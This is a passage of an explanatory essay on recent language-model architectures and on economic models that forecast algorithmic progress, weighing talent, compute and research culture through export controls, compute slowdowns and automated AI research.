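Today's transformers differ considerably from the original. The most widespread change is mixture of experts, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of the many small networks in a layer. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major open model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses it.

Attention has also begun to change. In a standard transformer, each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the memory required grows with the text. Linear attention removes the softmax, which makes it possible to add all the earlier information into one table S of fixed size. For each token, with query q, key k and value v, the simplest version computes

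new S = old S + v·kᵀ

output = new S · q

This is a kind of recurrent network because S carries a memory from token to token, but training can still process many tokens in parallel. Its weakness is that it adds new information to the table without removing the old. DeltaNet and its relatives first subtract some of what the table already holds under the same key, so a new value can replace an old one.

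In Kimi K3's version, called Kimi Delta Attention, each head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers. Ordinary attention with keys and values of length 128 would store 256 numbers per token, which at a million tokens is about 15,600 times as many as the table holds. But a fixed table can't preserve every detail of a long text, so K3 combines 69 linear-attention layers with 24 layers that attend to the whole text. In K3.1 Pro, an update Moonshot AI released in November 2026, those 24 layers use sparse attention, in which a learned selector picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token. K3 also has no marking of word positions, a feature Shazeer contributed to the original design.

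State-space models, such as Mamba, also have a fixed-size memory, but they come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. NVIDIA combines Mamba layers with attention in its open Nemotron 3 models. *Beyond Standard LLMs* lists diffusion language models among the alternatives. These models start with masked or scrambled text and refine many positions at once. They usually contain a transformer, so they change how a model generates text more than they change its architecture. The leading open models still generate text one token at a time.

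By late 2026, linear-attention hybrids had spread beyond one company. Raschka reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and a form of hyper-connections. Meta's Muse Glimmer still uses ordinary attention, with some layers limited to nearby text.

It is debatable whether any of this amounts to a new architecture. Raschka writes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, that the models of 2024 and 2025 look surprisingly similar to GPT-2, and asks whether researchers have mostly been polishing the same foundations. K3 departs further from GPT-2 than those models do, since three-quarters of its attention layers work partly like the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced. But the gain so far looks modest. The Batch, in *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, reports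 Moonshot AI's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure includes the effects of better data and training methods as well as the new architecture.

All these examples come from open models because their developers publish the designs. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* points out that published weights and technical reports let other teams study a design and build on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the architectures of their leading models, so one of them could have replaced much of the transformer without outsiders knowing. Any recent count of new architectures therefore includes only published ones.

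### What gets called a breakthrough

Researchers call an advance foundational only after later systems depend on it, which requires somebody to have scaled it up. In June 2017, the transformer was a good translation system and didn't yet meet this standard. A design that nobody scales can't meet it, however good it might have been. Breakthroughs may therefore seem rare partly because few new designs receive large investments.

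It can take decades for an advance to be recognized as a breakthrough. DeltaNet's method descends from Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers of the early 1990s. If linear-attention hybrids become dominant, historians may date a foundational advance to 1991, but otherwise that work will remain a minor part of the field's history. Any count of recent breakthroughs is therefore provisional and probably too low.

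How rare major architectures seem also depends on how researchers group improvements. Ten changes that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 would together cut it by a factor of nearly 14 if their gains multiplied fully, which is more than the transformer's measured gain over the LSTM in small models. Real gains overlap, so the total would be smaller. But a gain spread over ten papers looks like steady refinement, even when it is similar in size to the gain from a named design introduced in one paper.

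## How forecasting models combine researchers and computing power

New architectures appear too rarely for anyone to extrapolate the date of the next one, so forecasters model the overall rate of algorithmic progress, which they can at least estimate every year. Their models treat researchers and computing power as inputs and need a rule for combining them. Much of the dispute over whether talent or compute matters more is about the value of one number in that rule.

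### The research production function

The usual rule is a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

R = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, which can come from people or AI systems. α is the weight on compute, and ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research output.

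Suppose a laboratory starts with K = L = 1 and α = 0.5, so its output is 1. It then gets ten times as much labour but no new chips. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and

R = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

R = 1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

The gap widens as labour grows:

| Increase in labour | Output at σ = 2 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
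| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000-fold | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however many researchers the laboratory adds. At σ = 0, extra labour adds nothing. The formula is symmetrical here, so ten times the chips with the same researchers would also raise output only 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5. A low σ therefore means that having plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other, not that compute matters more than talent.

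A second equation turns research output into better algorithms:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. If β is positive, progress gets harder as algorithms improve. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The constant θ covers everything else that affects research productivity.

In these equations, forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, depend heavily on σ. Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, so L grows with A. If σ is above 1, research output grows too, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, research output levels off, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. A negative β seems unlikely, because human researchers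 alone could then have produced an explosion without any growth in their numbers.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose K and L so that

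ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. They then tried a different measure of compute, the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This measure assumes that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

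The same data can produce both results, as a hypothetical laboratory illustrates. Over several years, the price of a computing operation relative to wages falls to a quarter of its old level. In that time, the laboratory increases its research compute per employee 36-fold, and its training runs grow 40-fold.

| Measure of compute | Price relative to wages | Amount per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
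| Operations | Falls to a quarter | Rises 36-fold | 2.58 |
| Experiments as large as a full training run | Rises 10-fold | Falls by 10% | 0.05 |

The two rows show the same spending but count compute differently. If compute is counted in operations, it got cheaper and the laboratory bought far more of it, as if it were replacing people with chips. The laboratory hardly cut back on full-size experiments, however, even though each became ten times as expensive, as if it had no substitute for them.

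The data on research compute, which matter most for the second estimate, are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of full-size experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Epoch AI's later analysis suggests that the ratio was far off, because final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The error would not affect the estimate if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

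The higher estimate isn't secure either, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. In practice, 0.89 differs little from σ = 1 at first. With α = 0.5, ten times the labour would still raise output 2.9-fold, and the ceiling would be about 325 times the starting level. That ceiling might hardly affect a forecast for the next few years, but a forecast of unlimited acceleration would depend on whether it exists.

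Barnett's catalogue offers some independent evidence, because the compute behind published innovations grew much more slowly than the compute used in training runs. If useful experiments had to match the largest runs in compute, the two rates should have been similar, so the second estimate is probably too pessimistic about extra labour. But experiments did grow, and some gains depend on scale, so it is probably too optimistic to treat an operation in 2024 as equivalent to one in 2014.

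### Research taste as a third input

Whitfill and Wu count employees as if they were interchangeable, so their model can't represent the claim that a few people have unusually good judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives that judgement its own place. The group, which also wrote the scenario "AI 2027", separates coding labour, experiment compute and research taste, and defines taste as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In simplified form,

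research effort = taste × experiment throughput

The model calculates throughput from coding labour and experiment compute, using a production function like the one above with a default σ of about 0.87. It also discounts increases in either input. Ten times as much coding labour, for example, counts as only about three times as much, because people or programs working in parallel interfere with each other.

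Taste is outside the production function, so the limit on throughput doesn't apply to it. A laboratory with unlimited coding labour eventually has to wait for its chips, but if it doubles its taste, it learns twice as much from the same experiments. In the model, better taste can therefore make up for a shortage of compute in a way that more programmers can't. The model may overstate this effect. Researchers acquire much of their taste by watching experiments fail, as Noam Shazeer did in his first years in deep learning, so a shortage of compute could also slow the growth of taste.

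The model measures taste relative to human researchers. The median researcher at a leading company has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, which means they get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Between these points, each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by about 1.53. The model places AI systems on the same scale and assumes they gain a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so better algorithms improve taste even when the number of chips stays the same.

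This makes possible what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With chips fixed and throughput at its limit, taste grows as A^m while progress gets harder as A^β, so

growth rate of A ∝ A^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next. Otherwise, the process slows down until more compute arrives.

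Whether a taste-only singularity happens depends heavily on m, for which there is only a rough guess. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that ten times as much effective compute moves an AI system up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, with "huge error bars". If taste improved by the same 1.2 standard deviations, it would rise 1.66-fold, making m about 0.22. A taste-only singularity would then happen only if a tenfold improvement in algorithms made further progress less than 1.66 times as hard. If the true figure were 2.4 standard deviations, the singularity would still happen with progress becoming up to 2.8 times as hard.

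With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, a taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of simulations. The median simulation takes about five years to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence, but some take only months and others stall until the supply of chips grows. How fast AI taste improves is one of the settings that affect this interval most. Lifland's own forecast is somewhat faster, with a 60% chance that the interval is under three years, compared with 43% in the model.

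There is little evidence for these settings. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The modellers had a survey with 12 responses to check whether each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. When they replaced an earlier version of the model in December 2025, their forecast for fully automated coding moved about three to five years later, mostly because they had changed how they modelled automated research and less because of new evidence about AI.

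The model also averages taste across a company's researchers. Removing one person with a taste of 3.7 from a group of a thousand would lower the average by about a quarter of one percent, so losing someone like Shazeer would barely change the model's results. Averaging is reasonable if each researcher chooses only their own experiments, but not if a few people choose the direction for everyone. The modellers planned to replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

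*TastyBench*, a proposal for testing taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing what to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to go about it). Jakob Uszkoreit's proposal to remove recurrence was mainly strategic, while much of the tuning that made the transformer work was tactical. An AI system could become excellent at tuning long before it could make a proposal like Uszkoreit's, and a single number for taste would hide the difference.

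### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid choosing a production function, because they think nobody understands the role of AI systems in research well enough to write one down. They ask how strong the feedback loop is now. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems contribute more research, and the research improves the algorithms. In the version they compare with data, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if

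return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.

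There is almost no direct evidence about the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, in which case the gain per point would be even lower. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

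The gap between 9% and 15% makes that conclusion look more secure than it is. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8%, so a genuine fourfold gain would exceed it. If the real gain was only twofold, or about 4% per point, it would be below both thresholds.

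The loop can also weaken as it runs, because an input that AI doesn't supply may become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues mention human judgement, experiment compute, the compute that runs automated researchers, training data and training compute. They also show how progress can come in a temporary spurt. Suppose a system needs two algorithms whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

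If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, overall efficiency A is 1. If AI improves A₂ 100-fold and A₁ stays the same, A rises only to 1.98. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes many. AI could therefore speed up refinement considerably while doing little to produce the next transformer.

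In a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. This is one task and a single agent run, but the result fits the expectation of a spurt.

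### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that reduce all research to a quantity of labour. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

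His own model divides research into many tasks that are complements. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With half the tasks automated and a σ of 0.61 between tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise output less than sixfold. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, and the amount of automated labour doesn't grow.

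Tadepalli's condition is that two returns must both be above 1. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input:

0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

The rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year.

The return on capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of all research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. He estimates from 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He gets a capability return of 3.45 after removing the horizon growth that came from larger training runs.

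Both central estimates meet the condition, but their ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. His more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

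The efficiency result also depends on whether compute counts as a research input. Tadepalli divides by staff growth alone, because his model leaves out experiment compute. He cites an alternative that includes it, which raises research input growth from 0.86 to 1.15. The return on efficiency then falls from 1.07 to 0.80, and the central estimate no longer allows an explosion.

His measure of difficulty, which ranks tasks by how long a person needs to complete them, also suits some kinds of research better than others. Uszkoreit might have needed only an afternoon to suggest that a translation network could do without recurrence, but few other people would have suggested it given the same time. Judged by task length alone, an AI system might seem able to do this kind of work years before it could. The model also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain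 in efficiency on that task, so it leaves out the superhuman taste that drives the AI Futures Project's fastest scenarios.

### Where research culture enters

None of these models has a variable for research culture. In the equation for algorithmic progress, freedom, patience and good incentives would be part of θ, the constant that covers everything besides the listed inputs. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. If an institution became better at finding ideas, the data would show faster algorithmic progress but not its cause.

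Whitfill and Wu's data can't reveal such an effect either, because they cover companies' spending but not their discoveries. If good management raises the productivity of people and chips equally, a company has no reason to change the balance between them, so its K/L stays the same.

Omitting culture matters little if it raises productivity by a fixed factor. Suppose better institutions permanently doubled θ. In the equation above, with research input growing steadily, this eventually multiplies A by 2^(1/β) but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If λ and β are both 1, which fits a return to research of 1, algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been, a lead of about eight months if efficiency triples each year. If both are 0.5, the lead is about 15 months. Neither would change a forecast much when forecasters disagree by decades, and θ doesn't appear in the conditions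 for an explosion.

Secrecy could have a larger effect. If four companies of equal size stop publishing and all do the same work, the field's research effort falls to a quarter of what it could be. With λ and β at 1, this causes a one-time delay of about 15 months. But if duplication gets worse as the field grows, each doubling of researchers adds less than a doubling used to, and λ falls. Since λ multiplies both of Tadepalli's returns, a drop of about 7% in λ would bring his central estimate for efficiency below 1. Historical data would not show this in advance, because they come mostly from years when laboratories published more.

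Culture may also have distorted the estimates of σ, because compute became cheaper during the same years that laboratories came to believe in scaling. Whitfill and Wu adjust for lasting differences between companies but not for a change of belief that affected all of them. In the hypothetical laboratory, compute per employee rose 36-fold while its relative price fell to a quarter. If the new belief and cheaper compute each accounted for a sixfold rise, σ would be 1.3 instead of 2.58. If belief accounted for a ninefold rise and cheaper compute for the remaining fourfold, σ would be exactly 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

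The largest effect of culture may be on which problems a laboratory works on. Cunningham and colleagues leave taste, vision and the direction of research to future work, but their example with two algorithms shows how much the choice of problems could matter. Suppose the same amount of research could improve one algorithm 100-fold or both tenfold. With the same researchers and chips, a laboratory that concentrates on the algorithm with the quickest results would raise its overall efficiency from 1 to 1.98, while a laboratory that also works on the one with slower results would raise it to 10.

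## What each explanation predicts about AI progress

Forecasting models reduce the dispute to a few numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how easily additional researchers can make up for less compute. Events can provide a more direct test, because the talent, compute and culture explanations predict different outcomes when chips run short or AI systems take over research.

### If chips become scarce

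The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If compute produces breakthroughs, Chinese laboratories should develop few new methods. If talent or culture matters more, a laboratory with good researchers and management should keep developing them, even if it can't train the largest models.

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known case. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview in July 2024 (in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*) that supports two of the explanations. He said Chinese innovation lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people, but "definitely not capital". He also said DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

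The history of multi-head latent attention shows how both remarks can be true. The method needs only 5% to 13% as much memory as ordinary attention. Liang said a young researcher thought of it after reviewing how attention had developed, and that DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. Anyone at the company could use the training cluster without asking for approval.

The freedom that looks like evidence for culture was valuable because the cluster was large. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments behind latent attention took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s, NVIDIA's leading data-centre chips of 2020. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could have done that work in a day and a half, while a machine with eight of them would have needed five years. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, guessed that DeepSeek had access to far more chips than that, with over 50,000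 of NVIDIA's newer Hopper chips.

Liang denied that DeepSeek employed any "wizards". He said that the team behind its V2 model was mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, and that none had come back from a job abroad. This counts against the idea that only a few famous people can do such work. It is weaker evidence against talent in general, because DeepSeek recruits from China's best universities, and people in the industry told the interviewer that Liang has unusually good technical judgement.

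*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on a later flagship model, describes a transformer with new kinds of attention. On a million-token text, the model needs 27% of its predecessor's computation for each new token and 10% of the memory for keys and values. It uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so pretraining took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule. That is about half the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier. Yet DeepSeek puts the model's reasoning results only three to six months behind those of the best closed models.

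So a laboratory can stay close to the frontier with much less pretraining compute than its rivals probably use. This is partly due to DeepSeek's own ideas, but three years of advances by others had also made each operation more productive. It is also unclear whether a shortage of chips caused the new designs. Companies with plenty of chips also want to process long texts with less compute, and they keep their architectures secret, so they may have similar designs.

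A rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 may provide a better test, because it cuts Chinese laboratories' compute while leaving the same people under the same managers. The laboratories had been getting around the export controls by using NVIDIA chips in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, and the rule targets this remote access. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* judges that China already matches or beats the United States in engineering talent but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips.

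Even this test has a flaw, because Chinese developers face more than one restriction. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a CNBC report that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen through 2027. CNBC's reasons include both the loss of chips and efforts to limit distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

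A wider gap also wouldn't show that Chinese laboratories had stopped finding new methods, since training a large model takes chips under every explanation. Counting how often other laboratories adopt methods first published in China would be more informative. Z.ai, for example, adopted Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention, and Moonshot AI adopted latent attention. But outsiders can't count adoptions by American companies if those companies stay secretive.

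DeepSeek is trying to train its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chips ran finished models well but struggled with training. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) explains that the main difficulty is keeping ten thousand or more chips communicating quickly and recovering when some fail, not the individual chip. It forecasts no clear result before 2027.

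If V5 succeeds, it will show that Huawei's chips can train a leading model, but not that DeepSeek managed without NVIDIA's. Minutes of a meeting between Liang and his investors leaked in July 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. He added that DeepSeek needs them less than its larger competitors do, because it can "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that it buys from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese industry.

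The minutes also contain the clearest account of DeepSeek's culture. Collectively agreed tasks should take up no more than half of each employee's working time. Researchers can spend the rest on whatever interests them, if compute is available. Liang told the investors that good ideas come from idle curiosity, and that DeepSeek protects time for it by refusing to work on most products. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that employees have no performance targets and that "we do very few things."

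This is a founder's description of his own company to potential investors, and what DeepSeek has published so far fits it only partly. Its researchers have produced several methods that others use, which most companies, large or small, have not done. But all of these methods improve the transformer or its training. According to Huxiu, the company's October 2026 update to a smaller model lowered its cost and made it better at programming, with no clear improvement in general reasoning. DeepSeek's culture seems to have made it good at efficient refinement during a chip shortage, but nobody knows what it would do if it had enough chips.

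### If computing power grows more slowly everywhere

Export controls affect some companies more than others. Compute could also grow more slowly for the whole industry, for example if investors stop paying for ever larger data centres. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time.

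They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. For A they use the usual equation for algorithmic progress, with experiment compute as the only research input. If that compute keeps growing at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast, where λ is the return to extra research input and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If training compute and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, then

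growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. In this model, halving compute growth halves horizon growth, because slower compute growth slows both the discovery of better algorithms and the training of larger models.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same methods. The horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line on a log scale over about four orders of magnitude, although it flattened somewhat at the top. They estimate γ at about 0.45.

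They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute keeps growing at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14. A task length six doublings away at that point arrives three and a half years late, and one twelve doublings away arrives seven years late. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

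The forecast assumes that the compute explanation is right, so it can't be evidence for that explanation. But when Whitfill and colleagues gave human researchers twice the weight of compute in producing better algorithms, halving compute growth still lowered horizon growth by about 45%. One reason is that training compute raises the horizon directly, whatever produces the algorithms. The other is that OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, so even a large weight on people adds little growth. Someone who favors the talent explanation should therefore also expect a compute slowdown to slow AI progress, unless the supply of researchers starts growing much faster. Automated researchers could cause that, but the model explicitly excludes them.

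Research culture could offset a slowdown in compute growth if laboratories responded by looking harder for efficient methods, as DeepSeek may have done. A one-time efficiency gain would bring every later milestone forward by the same amount, while the delay from slower compute growth would get longer with each one.

The slowdown hasn't started, but one of the forecast's premises already looks doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues treat the horizon as having doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later found its estimates for recent models had been somewhat too high. Unless compute growth sped up as much, something else must have contributed. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate, which suggests a new method can speed up the trend without a matching rise in compute.

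### If AI systems do the research

The explanations' predictions differ most for automated researchers. If good judgement is scarce, AI systems that have it could speed up research enormously, while systems without it would add much less. If experiment compute is the limit, even excellent automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. If research culture matters most, the outcome depends on what the systems' owners ask for. For example, a company that rewards its agents for raising next month's test scores would get very fast refinement of its current methods.

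OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's figures show that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

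Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings behind this figure, so it could be too high. Even so, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress.

Simple arithmetic makes that finding less surprising. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work would take 74% of the original time, so the company would move about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which could increase the speedup. But as long as people lead most of the work, doubling the company's speed also requires saving a lot of time on the work they lead.

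The absence of a doubling therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. People may be holding the work back because the systems lack judgement, which would support the talent explanation, or everyone may be waiting for experiments to finish, which would support the compute explanation. A company could find out by randomly assigning teams to get either twice as many chips or twice as many agents, then comparing their progress. No laboratory has published such an experiment.

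Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with an OpenAI model and got a similar outcome.

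There were only two cases, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result separates two abilities that the companies' measurements combine. The agents could run experiments but did not turn them into research that experts on the same question accepted. A person had also chosen the question they started from, so even a success would have been little evidence of whether they could have made a proposal like Uszkoreit's.

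Someone could test for that ability directly by training a model only on text from before 2017 and asking it to improve machine translation. The model might well mention using attention alone somewhere in a list of a thousand suggestions. It would be harder for it to rank that suggestion near the top and keep working on it when early versions failed. But there may be too little text from before 2017 to train a model as capable as today's.

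Adding researchers may help less with ideas than with engineering. In his 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel asked about the common prediction that a million copies of Sutskever on a server would quickly produce superintelligence. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. He also believes that today's models are so alike because their developers pretrain them on the same data. If a thousand copies all favour the same 50 ideas, the laboratory will quickly finish testing them.

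Sutskever suggested making agents compete as a partial remedy. An agent that can see what the others are trying has a reason to try something else. This would be a way of designing a research culture for machines, and it might be easier than changing a human one, because a company can decide exactly what it rewards its agents for. The company would still need the compute to test the more unusual ideas, and someone or something to judge the results.

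### If human-level AI needs more breakthroughs

How much any of this matters depends on whether current methods are enough. Sutskever thinks they are not. He told Patel that about 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, when everyone scaled up the same recipe. He thinks present methods will "go some distance and then peter out", and that even a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything.

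His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compares a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He argues that models resemble the first student partly because companies design training tasks with the published tests in mind. That would explain how a model can do very well on difficult tests, yet introduce a new bug when asked to fix one and then bring back the old one.

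LeCun goes further and rejects language models as a path to human-level intelligence. Liang partly agrees, although his company, DeepSeek, builds them. He told his investors that the most important unsolved problem is getting models to keep learning on their own, and that DeepSeek doesn't yet know how to do it. Sutskever, who runs a very different company, has identified roughly the same gap and wants a system that learns on the job.

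Others expect existing methods to close that gap. Gwern wrote in 2022 that continual learning would simply happen once developers trained large models on data as it arrived. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that if current trends hold, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

The test results of 2026 favour this side, because they show that progress did not peter out within a year of Sutskever's interview. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. When it appeared in March, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch AI corrected and shortened the problem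 set in between.

Sutskever gave no such date. He said models would continue to improve, and that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. His claim about generalisation is hard to refute with test scores, because he thinks training aimed at tests inflates the scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests this claim better than most benchmarks do, since it uses hidden environments, but a model can still learn from practice on similar games.

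GPT-6 Astra may also contain a secret method as important as the one behind o1. The scores therefore show that AI could improve greatly without a *published* breakthrough, but not that scaling up the old method was enough.

If new ideas are needed, the talent explanation predicts that someone with exceptional judgement can find them at a small company. The compute explanation predicts that the richest laboratories will find them first or catch up almost at once. The culture explanation predicts that large laboratories will be at a disadvantage, because their managers prefer safer investments. Sutskever made this argument when he said that companies loved scaling because they knew more data and compute would give them something, whereas telling researchers to "come up with something" offers no such assurance.

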